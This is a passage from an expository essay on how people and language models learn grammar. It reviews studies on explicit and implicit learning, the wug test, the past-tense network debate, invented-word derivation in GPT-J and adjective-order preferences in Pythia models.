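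Much longer experience can narrow the gap. Hanna, Shtyrov and colleagues (2016), in *Early neurophysiological indices of second language morphosyntax learning*, tested 14 native English speakers and 28 native Chinese speakers. Participants heard hundreds of two-word sentences such as "he kicks" and "we kicks" while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. Both sentences used the same audio recording of "kicks", so the sound of the verb could not explain a different response to "we kicks".

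The researchers looked for a response that normally begins about a tenth of a second after a listener can recognise the critical part of a word. It occurs even when people pay no attention. The response was stronger for "we kicks" in native speakers and in the more proficient Chinese speakers, but not in the less proficient ones. Chinese verbs do not change to agree with their subjects, so the proficient speakers must have learned this as part of English. Many had presumably also been taught the -s rule at school.

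### Can a rule turn into an intuition?

Researchers on second languages have argued for decades about whether a rule learned at school can become intuitive, as it may seem to have done for the proficient speakers. Stephen Krashen denied that it can, holding that people acquire a language by understanding it and that the rules they consciously learn remain separate, however long they practise. On his view, the Hungarian child who finally says "little red house" without thinking has acquired the pattern separately, from the English he has heard and read.

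Robert DeKeyser compares learning a language to learning other skills, in which people start with instructions and stop needing them after enough practice. In 1995 he taught people a small invented language, and those who were given the rules did clearly better than those who had to infer them. But DeKeyser admitted that the test may have given them time to use the rules consciously.

Rod Ellis and Nick Ellis take positions in between. Rod Ellis thinks learners can convert some rules, such as the one about -s, into implicit knowledge, but only when they are ready for them. Nick Ellis thinks explicit knowledge never turns into implicit knowledge but can help to create it, for instance by making learners notice endings they would otherwise miss.

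Smolensky's idea that practising with a rule builds direct connections, which eventually work without the rule, supports something like Nick Ellis's view. The learner would not have the connections without the rule, but the rule has not turned into them, and he may still be able to recite it. DeKeyser could call this process conversion, so the dispute is partly about words. The remaining question is whether deliberate practice with a rule can produce the same fast processing as years of ordinary exposure. Krashen's claim that such practice contributes nothing looks too strong, but Hanna and colleagues' results do not refute it, because their proficient speakers had probably had plenty of both practice and exposure.

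Individual differences could help settle this question if the tests were better. Buffington and Morgan-Short (2019) conclude that research so far largely supports a role for both declarative and procedural memory in learning a second language.

### Native speakers who differ

The argument about adjectives assumes that native speakers share one grammar, which they all acquired without effort. The linguist Ewa Dąbrowska has collected evidence against this. In 2010 she and James Street reported that some English speakers with little formal education had difficulty with passives and with sentences such as "Every basket has a dog in it", which they confused with "Every dog is in a basket". University-educated speakers rarely made such mistakes. A little training greatly improved the scores of those who had struggled, so they probably lacked experience with the constructions rather than the ability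 to learn them.

Llompart and Dąbrowska then asked what kind of memory predicts how well native speakers know their language. They tested 40 British university students and 20 students at vocational colleges. Participants had five seconds to read each of 60 sentences and decide whether it was correct. Half of the sentences contained errors that foreign learners often make, for example with plurals, the past tense or the -s on verbs. The university students got 91.5 per cent right and the vocational students 72.1 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

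Grammar scores correlated strongly with two tests of explicit memory, recalling strings of digits (0.64) and learning foreign words for pictures (0.65). They did not correlate significantly with either measure from the serial reaction time task. Grammar scores also correlated strongly with vocabulary (0.70). Llompart and Dąbrowska take this to support *usage-based* theories, in which people learn grammar and words in the same way and store them in the same form. The results are hard to reconcile with a version of Ullman's model in which native speakers learn grammar almost entirely through procedural memory.

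The most serious weakness is the measure of implicit learning. The university students slowed by an average of 22 milliseconds when the sequence stopped, but the vocational students slowed by only 3, and individual scores varied greatly. If a third of the participants, as a group, showed almost no learning on the test, the test's failure to predict their grammar means little.

The other correlations are probably inflated, because combining two groups that differ on nearly every measure makes nearly all the measures correlate. To account for this, Llompart and Dąbrowska included group membership in a further analysis. Memory for digits still predicted language scores in both groups, but memory for foreign words predicted them only among the vocational students.

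The grammar test may also have measured more than grammar. It was written and timed, which favours practised readers, and the request for "proper English sentences" may have reminded some people of school. Someone from a part of England where people say "she walk" has good reason to accept a verb without its -s. Digit recall is a common part of intelligence tests, so it may partly reflect how well people cope with tests in general. Yet a gap of nearly 20 percentage points is large, and earlier studies had also found that language scores rise with education.

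Schooling could produce such a gap directly, by teaching grammar, or indirectly, by getting people to read. Books contain many constructions that are rare in conversation, so a person who reads little may not have met them often. Llompart and Dąbrowska found that people who said they read more had somewhat better grammar scores, with a correlation of 0.32, but reading made no significant difference once they accounted for the other measures. They suspect that asking people how much they read is too crude a measure. Dąbrowska had earlier found a small effect of reading on grammar, and larger effects on vocabulary and common word combinations, even after allowing for intelligence and education. Better grammar may also lead people to read more, since those who find complicated sentences easy are more likely to enjoy books.

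Even if explicit memory helps people learn their native grammar, they may still apply that grammar without being aware of it. A child who can hold a long sentence in mind is more likely to pick up the pattern in it, but may never become aware of the pattern. Llompart and Dąbrowska measured participants' memory abilities and correct answers, but not what they knew about the rules. Their results count much more against the idea that people learn their native grammar only implicitly than against the idea that they use it without awareness.

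Native speakers therefore probably use their grammar mostly implicitly but learn some of it explicitly, and the balance is likely to vary between constructions. A sentence type that people meet mainly in print, and perhaps discuss at school, leaves more room for explicit learning than one that every toddler hears. Adjective order is probably learned largely implicitly, because children hear phrases like "little red" long before they can read. But Llompart and Dąbrowska's test did not measure adjective order separately, and their results are a good reason to test people outside universities before agreeing with Forsyth that every English speaker uses the same order.

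## Invented words: do people and networks use rules or analogies?

Even if native speakers learn most of their grammar implicitly, they could be learning a set of rules or a large stock of remembered examples. We can rarely tell which from ordinary speech, because someone who says "witches" may be applying a rule for plurals or repeating a word she has heard. But nobody has heard the plural of the invented word "gutch". A speaker who says "gutches" must have worked it out, either from a rule (add -es after a "ch" sound) or by analogy with "witches" and "crutches".

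### The wug test

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psychologist Jean Berko used this idea to find out what children know about word endings. She showed each child a picture of a birdlike animal, called it a wug, then pointed to two of them and let the child finish the sentence "There are two…". Another card showed a man who knew how to rick and had done the same thing yesterday. She tested 61 first-graders and a smaller group of preschoolers, all between four and seven, as well as 12 adult college graduates.

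| Word | Real or invented | Children who got it right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| wugs | invented | 91 |
| ricked | invented | 73 |
| glasses | real | 91 |
| tasses | invented | 36 |
| melted | real | 73 |
| motted | invented | 33 |

Most children could add a plain -s or -ed to a new word, but not an ending that adds a syllable. Neither analogy nor the adult rule easily explains what they did with "tass". Nine in ten children knew "glasses", so a child who reasoned by analogy with the most similar word she knew should have said "tasses", as should a child with the adult rule. Most said "two tass" instead, with great conviction. Perhaps they knew that plurals end in an "s" sound and thought that "tass" already had one.

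Berko included the verbs "bing" and "gling" because nearly all real verbs like them are irregular, such as "sing" and "cling". Half of the adults gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of "bing", and three-quarters gave "glang" or "glung" for "gling". These adults were evidently relying on similar verbs, since the general rule gives "binged". Only one of 86 children said "bang". Few could even produce "rang", so Berko thought they had no model to generalise from.

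Berko took a child's correct plural for an invented word, such as "wugs" for "wug", as evidence that the child knows a rule, "albeit unconsciously". It is good evidence that the child has not simply memorised plurals, but it does not show that the child has a rule, because an analogy with "bug", "rug" and "mug", which all take -s, gives the same answer. It also does not show what the child is aware of, although Berko's other questions suggest that children understand little about how their words are built. For example, one child explained that Friday is a day for fried fish.

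### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English often say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed", and finally "came" again. Many researchers thought that children in the middle stage must have discovered the rule of adding "-ed", since they had not heard "comed" from adults. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland showed in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a neural network could go through the same stages without being given a rule.

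Rumelhart and McClelland's network receives the sounds of a verb and has to produce the sounds of its past tense. To represent sounds with units that are either on or off, they broke each word into overlapping groups of three. "Cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. Giving every possible group its own unit would take more than 40,000 units, so they described the groups by features of their sounds instead. One unit, for example, turns on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as in "came" and "take". The network has 460 units for the verb and another 460 for the past tense, and every verb unit connects to every past-tense unit. Similar-sounding verbs share many units, so learning one verb affects the network's answers for others like it.

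To produce an answer, each output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the input units that are on. The total determines how likely it is to come on:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(total − threshold) ÷ T))

T sets how random the network's responses are. Suppose three input units are on, each with a connection of strength 15, the threshold is 0, and T is 15. The total input is 45, so the output unit comes on about 95 per cent of the time.

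During training, the network compares its output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, its connections from all the active input units become stronger by 1 and its threshold falls by 1. If it came on when it should have stayed off, those connections become weaker by 1 and its threshold rises by 1. Units that were right do not change.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through the list, it had learned them fairly well. The researchers then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell at once, and for roughly the next 20 rounds the network favoured forms like "comed" over forms like "came". The many regular verbs had pushed its connections towards adding -ed, and smaller adjustments accommodated the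 exceptions only later. By the end of training, the network made almost no errors.

The network also handled many of the 86 verbs it had not been trained on. For 60 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was among its strong responses. For the irregular verbs "weep" and "cling", it produced "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged".

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a mechanism can produce regular behaviour even though it contains "no explicit representation of the rule". They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. Their network, like Smolensky's network for electrical circuits, shows that orderly behaviour doesn't require a stored rule, but it doesn't show that children form the past tense in the same way.

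### The case for a rule and a memory

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince answered that the network was a poor model of children and that its failures were evidence for rules. They complained that it made errors on a large percentage of its test verbs. For six regular verbs, including "jump", it produced no response strong enough to count. It produced "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail", and "toureder" for "tour". Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated this objection, arguing that such responses were mostly weak and that the children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. But children who failed on "mot" or "bod" usually just repeated the verb, a much more sensible mistake than "membled".

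Pinker and Prince also criticized how the network represents words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both words break down into the same groups of three sounds, so the network represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no such groups in common, although they sound alike. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, so a network that receives only sounds cannot produce "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other unless it also has a way to represent which word it was given.

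The training schedule was another weakness. Regular verbs made up 20 per cent of the first ten verbs and 80 per cent of the full 420, and the network began to produce forms like "comed" as soon as the proportion changed. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively. But for the explanation to work, the share of regular verbs must also rise sharply just before children start making these errors. Pinker and Prince called this explanation of the stages "demonstrably incorrect".

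Their own account combines a general rule that adds -ed to any verb with a memory for irregular forms. A form stored in memory, such as "went", blocks the rule. In the version that Pinker and others later developed, memory also extends irregular patterns to similar words, which explains why adults give "bang" as the past tense of "bing". A child says "comed" when she has learned the rule but fails to retrieve "came" in time.

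In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson draw three predictions from this theory. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, it should apply to all words regardless of their sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately. A network theory predicts the opposite in each case. Berko's figures seem to support gradual learning, since 76 per cent of preschoolers and 97 per cent of first-graders said "wugs". However, the children might each have learned the rule suddenly, at different ages.

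Later networks avoided many of the original faults. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that reads the sounds of a word in order, so it doesn't need groups of three. It learned the past tense almost perfectly, and its responses to invented verbs resembled people's. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting points. Its match to people varied between runs, and even the combined results fitted people's judgments less well than those of an older program that used rules. This left it uncertain whether such networks extend the past tense to new verbs as people do.

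Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate. This is partly because words like "wug" and "rick" can't settle it, since a rule and an analogy lead to the same form when a pattern has hardly any exceptions.

### Turning invented adjectives into nouns

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a pattern with many exceptions. English turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able overwhelmingly take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but those in -ive and -ous can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "effectiveness".

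For each of these four endings, the researchers generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They tested GPT-J, an older language model. Its training text is public, so they could check that it contained neither the adjectives nor their nouns. They compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns for each adjective.

Two much simpler programs learned from the adjectives and nouns in the same text. One finds patterns that words share, turns them into rules, and applies the most reliable rule that fits a new word. The other uses no rules, but stores all the words and gives the most weight to those that sound most like the new one. Each program came in two versions, one counting each different word once and the other counting every occurrence, so that common words had more influence.

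The programs disagree about "pepulative". The rule-based program has learned that -ity follows -tive, so it says "pepulativity". For the analogy program, the closest words include "manipulative", whose noun is "manipulativeness" 1,544 times in the text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Suppose that its memory held just three nouns. (The similarities and the figure for "relativity" are invented.)

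| Stored noun | Similarity of its adjective to "pepulative" | Occurrences | Similarity × occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| manipulativeness | 0.5 | 1,544 | 772 |
| manipulativity | 0.5 | 26 | 13 |
| relativity | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 |

The suffix -ness scores higher (772 to 513) when every occurrence of a word is counted, because "manipulativeness" is both common and similar to "pepulative", but -ity scores higher (0.55 to 0.5) when each word is counted once. The full programs, which use thousands of words, produced the same results. GPT-J favored "pepulativeness", as did the analogy program that counted every occurrence.

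All the programs agreed on the adjectives in -able and -ish, and fitted GPT-J equally well. For the other two endings, the table gives the percentage of invented adjectives on which each program or model agreed with GPT-J and with the majority of 22 native speakers:

| | GPT-J, -ive | GPT-J, -ous | People, -ive | People, -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word once | 66 | 66 | 72 | 56 |
| Rules, every occurrence | 66 | 61 | 68 | 52 |
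| Analogy, each word once | 62 | 61 | 76 | 64 |
| Analogy, every occurrence | 69 | 70 | 70 | 52 |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44 | 40 |

Hofmann and colleagues say that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules for this task, but the comparison with the programs is too weak to show that. Analogy fitted GPT-J best for both endings, but for -ive its lead over the better set of rules was small enough to be due to chance. Even the best program agreed with GPT-J on only about seven adjectives in ten, and guessing would agree on about five. A better rule-based program might also fit GPT-J as well as analogy did.

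The researchers' second argument is based on real words. They reason that if GPT-J formed nouns like "selfishness" by a rule, it would not need to store them, so it should be no more confident about common ones than about rare ones. But it was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in its training text than about those that occurred ten times or fewer. This was true of every ending they tested, and the difference was smallest for the most regular endings. They conclude that regular and irregular patterns lie on a continuum, with no separate rule for the regular ones.

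This is good evidence that GPT-J stores even regular nouns. But a network that learns to predict text can be expected to store common words, whether or not it uses them to form new ones. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model could memorise examples but generalise only by rules. Together, their two arguments make analogy the more likely explanation for -ive and -ous, though something more like a rule could still operate where there are hardly any exceptions.

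### How people differed from the models

The analogy program that counted each word once agreed best with the native speakers. It beat the corresponding rules by only two adjectives out of 50 for -ive and four for -ous, so this is only weak evidence that people use analogy rather than rules. The difference between people and GPT-J is more striking. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people consider how many different words follow a pattern, so "manipulativeness" counts once however often they have seen it, whereas GPT-J gives more weight to words that appeared often in its training data.

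They found a similar difference with rare words. People tend to find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people gave higher familiarity ratings to those made of recognisable parts, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities than the rest.

GPT-4 agreed with people even less often than GPT-J did, and the researchers thought that larger models might be getting less human-like. But they had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it directly which noun it preferred, and its answers may differ from what it would write. The human volunteers also came from a university community, and people vary considerably in how much they like -ity. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

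Recent tests have not settled whether newer models generalise as people do. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a new wug test with 30 invented words, given to both people and models. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, presumably because larger communities produce more text. The researchers made the words by changing the first consonant of real ones and leaving the endings intact, so a correct answer could come from either a rule or an analogy with the real word.

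*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) uses a better pattern for this purpose. In Spanish, "pongo" (I put) shares its unusual stem with "ponga" and "pongas" but not with "pones" (you put). The study trained networks of the same general type as language models on such verbs and compared their answers for 15 invented verbs with those of 107 Spanish speakers. The networks learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to new verbs as the speakers did.

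The most rule-like result concerns the choice between "a" and "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines three language models, which represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to whether a word begins with a vowel sound. They then created 500 artificial nouns as lists of numbers, with no spelling, and had the models translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a…" followed by one of these nouns. Moving a noun along that direction strongly shifted the models' choice between "a" and "an", even though the models could not have memorised an article for it.

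The choice of article therefore depended on a single property of the noun, roughly as in the schoolbook rule. But an analogy that compared only the first sounds of words would produce the same result.

### How different are rules and analogies?

The linguist Ronald Langacker thinks that rules and examples differ only in degree. In *The Rule Controversy* (1990), he describes how a speaker who knows "jar lid", "door knob" and "pencil eraser" can extract a shared pattern, in which the second noun names the thing and the first describes it. This pattern is Langacker's equivalent of a rule. The speaker also keeps narrower patterns and the familiar compounds themselves, and any of them can influence how she forms or judges a new compound. If the same account holds for verbs, she would have a very general pattern for -ed and a narrow one for "sing" and "ring", and the two would compete when she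 meets "bing".

Rumelhart and McClelland came to a similar view of their network. They wrote that one could call it a single large rule or a store of examples, but that neither description is quite right because similar verbs blend together in the same connections. One can still call the result a rule, as long as "rule" doesn't mean a statement that the network looks up.

The evidence about people is clearest for irregular patterns. Adults who give "bang" as the past tense of "bing" are generalising from similar verbs, and both sides of the past-tense debate now accept this. It is still unresolved whether "wugs" comes from a separate rule or from the same process. For networks, Rumelhart and McClelland showed that a separate rule is unnecessary, and GPT-J seems to rely on similar words when a pattern varies. But it weights those words differently than people do, so even if both use analogy,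 their analogies differ.

Adjective order has exceptions, such as "big bad wolf", so it is more like the choice between -ity and -ness than like the plural of "wug". Adjective pairs that never appear together in a model's training data can therefore test whether the model has learned more than a list of familiar phrases.

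## Adjective order in speakers and in language models

Forsyth's list doesn't clearly settle the order of the phrase that began the argument, because it has no class for temperature. Mounk preferred "the little warm red house" to "the warm little red house". If "warm" counts as an opinion, as it might for a cosy house, the list puts it first, which gives the order Mounk rejected. A longer list of thirteen classes, published by the linguist Gary-John Scott in 2002, puts temperature after size, as Mounk did. Yet "a warm little house" is also ordinary English. Researchers need to establish what the order is before they can test whether language models have learned it.

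### A list with exceptions

The lists match at least some of speakers' intuitions. Sproat and Shih, in *The Cross-Linguistic Distribution of Adjective Ordering Restrictions* (1991), give the order quality, size, shape, colour, provenance, which allows "small green Chinese vase" and excludes "green Chinese small vase". In *Adjective Orders in English and Romanian*, Trușcă and Bleotu asked people to rate phrases. Speakers of British English found "tiny blue butterfly" natural and "blue tiny butterfly" unnatural, and they were just as strict about the other combinations of quality, size and colour.

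But contrast can reverse the order. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from the linguist Alexandra Teodorescu, in which someone who would normally say "a large wooden box" can say "Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one." The imaginary speaker with three weighted preferences did the same when she asked for "the red small box".

*Universal linguistic hierarchies are not innately wired* reports that people did not need extra time to process a reversed phrase, and that for some combinations it was hard to find any preference for the supposedly correct order. This counts against a single rigid order that everyone is born with. It also counts against defending the list by treating contrast as a special condition that suspends the normal order, because reversed phrases should then take longer to process. The findings don't invalidate the British ratings,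 since people may find a phrase odd without being slow to read it.

### What might explain the order

Scontras, Degen and Goodman (2017), in *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences*, propose that less subjective adjectives go closer to the noun. In "the big blue box", for example, "big" is the more subjective adjective because two people can disagree about whether a box is big without either being wrong, but will rarely disagree about whether it is blue. The researchers had 28 people rate 26 adjectives from "completely objective" to "completely subjective". Another 45 people moved a slider to show which of two phrases, such as "the red small chair" and "the small red chair", sounded more natural. An adjective's average subjectivity rating explained 85 per cent of the variation in how far from the noun people preferred it to be.

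People's preferences also weakened as the difference in subjectivity shrank, until they were about evenly split on pairs like "yellow" and "square". We would expect this if speakers had weighted preferences rather than a list of classes, though an even split could also mean that individuals have firm but opposite preferences. Size words tended to come before "good" and "bad" in these ratings, so "big bad wolf" breaks Forsyth's list but fits the pattern that Scontras and his colleagues measured.

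The theory did less well with a wider range of 78 adjectives, where subjectivity explained 51 per cent of the variation. The figure rose to 61 per cent without superlatives such as "biggest", which come first whatever they mean, and to 70 per cent without four more adjectives that fitted badly. Leaving out superlatives is reasonable, but the other four ("entrepreneurial", "solid", "current" and "daily") have nothing obvious in common, and dropping them after seeing the results makes the theory look more accurate than it is.

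*On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* suggests that subjectivity affects adjective order because this helps listeners identify what a speaker means. In "the big blue box", "blue" combines with "box" first, and "big" then applies to the blue boxes. If the first step uses a property that the speaker and listener agree on, they are more likely to end up with the same box. *Subjectivity-based adjective ordering maximizes communicative success* further supports this idea. The explanation also fits languages such as Mokilese, in which adjectives follow the noun in the reverse of the English order.

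An older theory, from the English grammarian Henry Sweet in 1898, says that the adjective most closely connected with the noun in meaning goes next to it. Researchers can estimate this connection from text with *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI = log [P(adjective and noun together) ÷ (P(adjective) × P(noun))]

If "wooden" makes up one in a thousand adjectives overall but one in fifty of those that describe boxes, the ratio in square brackets is 20. Under the theory, "wooden" then goes closer to "box" than any adjective with a lower ratio. Shorter adjectives also tend to come before longer ones, and common adjectives before rare ones. With superlatives excluded, Scontras and colleagues could explain 61 per cent of the variation using subjectivity alone, and 70 per cent after adding length and frequency.

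Linguists have no complete rule for adjective order. According to Jumelet and colleagues, the best models that combine several factors, which William Dyer and others evaluated in 2023, explain only about 71 per cent of people's preferences. This makes it less surprising that ordinary speakers can't state the rule. They may have nothing to report because the pattern comes from many competing pressures and can't be stated briefly.

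### Testing models on 9,396 sentences

Jumelet and his colleagues collected 9,396 sentences containing a noun with two adjectives, from Wikipedia, books and transcribed conversations. They made a second version of each sentence with the adjectives swapped, changing "a full athletic scholarship" to "an athletic full scholarship", for example. They then calculated how strongly a language model preferred the original:

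preference = log P(original order) − log P(swapped order)

A positive result means that the model assigns the original a higher probability. In the earlier invented example, "little red house" was forty times as probable as "red little house", so the preference is about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 40.

One of the real sentences comes from a conversation in which somebody said "these wooden old chairs". The largest model's preference for that phrase on its own was −6.9, which means, assuming natural logarithms, that it gave "old wooden chairs" about a thousand times the probability. With the rest of the sentence included, the preference was −6.0, or about four hundred times. The model put age before material, as Forsyth's list does, but the researchers had to count this as an error because the speaker had used the opposite order. Their accuracy figure is the percentage of sentences with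 a positive preference, so it measures agreement with the order each speaker or writer happened to use.

They mainly tested Pythia, a family of eight models whose training text is public. When the models were given the preceding part of the sentence, accuracy rose from 85.0 per cent for the smallest, which has 70 million connections, to 91.7 per cent for the largest, which has 12 billion. Accuracy levelled off at about a billion connections, but certainty kept rising with size. Four newer models from other families scored between 89 and 91 per cent.

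Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout its training, so the researchers could also see when the preferences appeared. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had largely formed them after about 1.5 per cent of its training. That is early in training, but it amounts to about 4.5 billion of the 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the full training text, which is still a lot of language by human standards.

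### How far counting goes

Nearly all of the adjective pairs in the test also occurred in Pythia's training text. Jumelet and colleagues therefore asked how well one could do by looking up which order of the two adjectives was more common there, without using a language model at all. They also tried some of the linguists' predictors on the same phrases:

| Method | Original order chosen (%) |
|---|---|
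| More frequent adjective first | 55.2 |
| Adjective with the higher PMI next to the noun | 62.4 |
| More subjective adjective first | 69.3 |
| More common order of all three words | 76.7 |
| More common order of the two adjectives | 86.8 |
| Largest Pythia model, phrase alone | 88.1 |
| Largest Pythia model, with the preceding text | 91.7 |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Counts of all three words do worse than counts of the adjectives alone because many of the full phrases never occur in the training text. Given only the phrase, the model beats the adjective counts by just 1.3 percentage points. It also beats subjectivity by a wide margin, but so do the counts, which don't explain why English speakers prefer one order to another.

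The preceding text accounts for most of the model's remaining advantage, though not always in ways that involve adjective order. One speaker in the collection asked "did they sing it's an old grand flag", and the model's preference for "grand old flag" nearly doubled when it was given the words before the phrase, presumably because it had learned the song. In two of the examples where context helped most, the software that found the phrases had mistaken a verb for an adjective. The verbs were "busy" in Shakespeare's "busy giddy minds" and "bandy" in Tolkien's "bandy crooked words". Pythia's training text also includes Wikipedia and many books, so it probably contains some of the test sentences.

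But context also provides useful information about adjective order. The true beginning of a sentence strengthened the preference for the original order in 65 per cent of cases, while the beginnings of randomly chosen sentences did so in only 40 per cent. However, adjective pairs that occur in both orders benefited no more from context than the rest did, even though context would be most useful for such pairs to a speaker who wanted to draw a contrast.

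### Pairs the model had not seen

A table of counts is useless for a pair that never occurs in the text, but only 39 of the 9,396 test pairs were missing from Pythia's full training text, too few to draw conclusions from. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted the adjective pairs in the first tenth of the training text, batch by batch, and tested each saved copy of the model on pairs that had not yet appeared in either order when it was saved.

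At best, the models chose the original order for about 85 per cent of these pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as training went on, probably because the pairs that remained unseen were increasingly unusual and so harder.

This is good evidence that the models do more than memorise pairs. They must have learned something about each adjective separately, for example that "wooden" usually stands right next to its noun, or that it behaves like "plastic" and "metal". However, the test included the preceding text, so the models could also have used the word just before the phrase. An adjective that often follows "the" is likely to come first, whatever the second adjective is. Jumelet and his colleagues call the generalisation robust in their summary but limited in their discussion. Both descriptions are fair, since the models do well on new pairs but still follow the counts closely where counts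 exist.

### "These two fluffy dogs"

Adjectives also have a fixed place among other words that modify a noun. English speakers say "these two fluffy dogs", with the demonstrative ("these") first, then the numeral, then the adjective. When people learn an invented language from phrases with a single modifier and then have to combine two, they tend to put the adjective closest to the noun and the demonstrative furthest away, even if their native language does the opposite.

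Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a similar task. They took 100 million words and word pieces from Wikipedia and split up every noun phrase that combined these kinds of modifier, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They trained five models at each of three sizes on the resulting text and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases. The smallest models preferred the normal English order in 76 per cent of cases, the middle-sized models in 73 per cent and the largest in 70 per cent.

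The models shared the human preference without having seen the combinations, but they differed from people in where it was strongest. People's preference is usually strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective, and a native speaker would hardly hesitate between "these fluffy dogs" and "fluffy these dogs". The models' preference was weakest for this combination, and by one measure the smallest models showed no reliable preference. The models' preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, where the two smaller sizes chose the normal order 94 per cent of the time.

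The source of the models' preference is unclear. Adjectives had the highest average PMI with their nouns and demonstratives the lowest, which would explain the normal order if the models relied on it. But PMI predicted their choices in individual phrases only slightly better than chance. Another possible clue is that the researchers did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" stayed in the training text. A model that treated "these" like "the" could work out "these two dogs" from them. (It should then have done equally well with "these fluffy dogs", so this cannot be the whole story.)

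The experiment did not test the order of adjectives relative to one another, because Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld treated a string such as "little red" as a single block. Jumelet and his colleagues have proposed removing every sentence with two adjectives before a noun, which would test Mounk's example more directly.

### "Men and women"

English speakers say "salt and pepper" far more often than "pepper and salt", though both are grammatical. *Frozen Binomials on the Web* (2020) found that the order of such pairs rarely changes over time in online text, but that simple factors predict it poorly. Speakers probably have to memorize many of these pairs individually, which makes them a useful comparison with adjectives.

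In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 75 pairs in each of eight languages and compared how often each order occurs on the web with the probabilities from six language models. The models usually gave a higher probability to the more common order but were less good at matching how much more common it was. For instance, if "men and women" made up 70 per cent of the occurrences of that pair, a model might give it 95 per cent. Some of this mismatch may reflect differences between the web collections and the models' training text.

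The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's internal activity, to predict how one-sided each pair is. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the real figures, so the model contains some information about preference strength that its output does not fully reflect. They then shifted the activity along the direction the probe had found. Shifting it one way weakened the model's word-order preferences in general, but shifting it the other way also weakened its preference for "men and women". If the direction simply controlled preference strength, one of the shifts should have made preferences stronger. The shifts may have partly disrupted the model instead.

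### From matching preferences to matching mechanisms

A table of adjective pairs matches the order English writers use nearly 87 per cent of the time, yet it does not have a native speaker's competence. The models' 92 per cent therefore cannot establish that they order adjectives the way people do. It does show that ordinary text contains enough information to learn most of the pattern without explicit programming. The results for unseen pairs also rule out the simplest mechanism, which is memorising only pairs. But stored adjective classes, analogy with similar adjectives or weighted preferences could each produce those results.

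Mismatches are more informative, provided the model and the person learned from similar evidence. The models for which "these two dogs" was easier than "these fluffy dogs" were trained only on altered Wikipedia text, while the people who learned invented languages already spoke a real one. Their results might differ because of how they learn or what they had learned before.

Relying on familiar adjective pairs would not in itself make a model unlike a person. Jumelet and colleagues point out that speakers also reuse combinations they have met often, and that nobody has detailed data on how people balance memory and generalisation when they order adjectives. Researchers could collect such data by asking speakers to judge pairs ranging from very common to completely new, then checking whether their preferences weaken at the same point as a model's.

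## Whether language models tell grammatical from merely likely sentences

Jumelet and colleagues counted a model as right about adjective order when it gave the original phrase a higher probability than the swapped one. Native speakers seem to do more than this. They hear that "a green great dragon" is wrong and hear nothing wrong with "a great mauve dragon", though both are very rare. Hardly anyone had ever had a reason to say Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but people recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse. Chomsky predicted that if strings of words were ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

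In 2023, the linguist Roni Katzir argued that because language models learn only to predict text, the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to them. He gave ChatGPT the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. ChatGPT chose "are", which is common but doesn't agree with "duck". One answer from a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence, but Katzir's objection doesn't depend on it. If he is right, a model can avoid "a green great dragon" without anything like a speaker's sense that the phrase is wrong.

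### A common mistake and an unusual sentence

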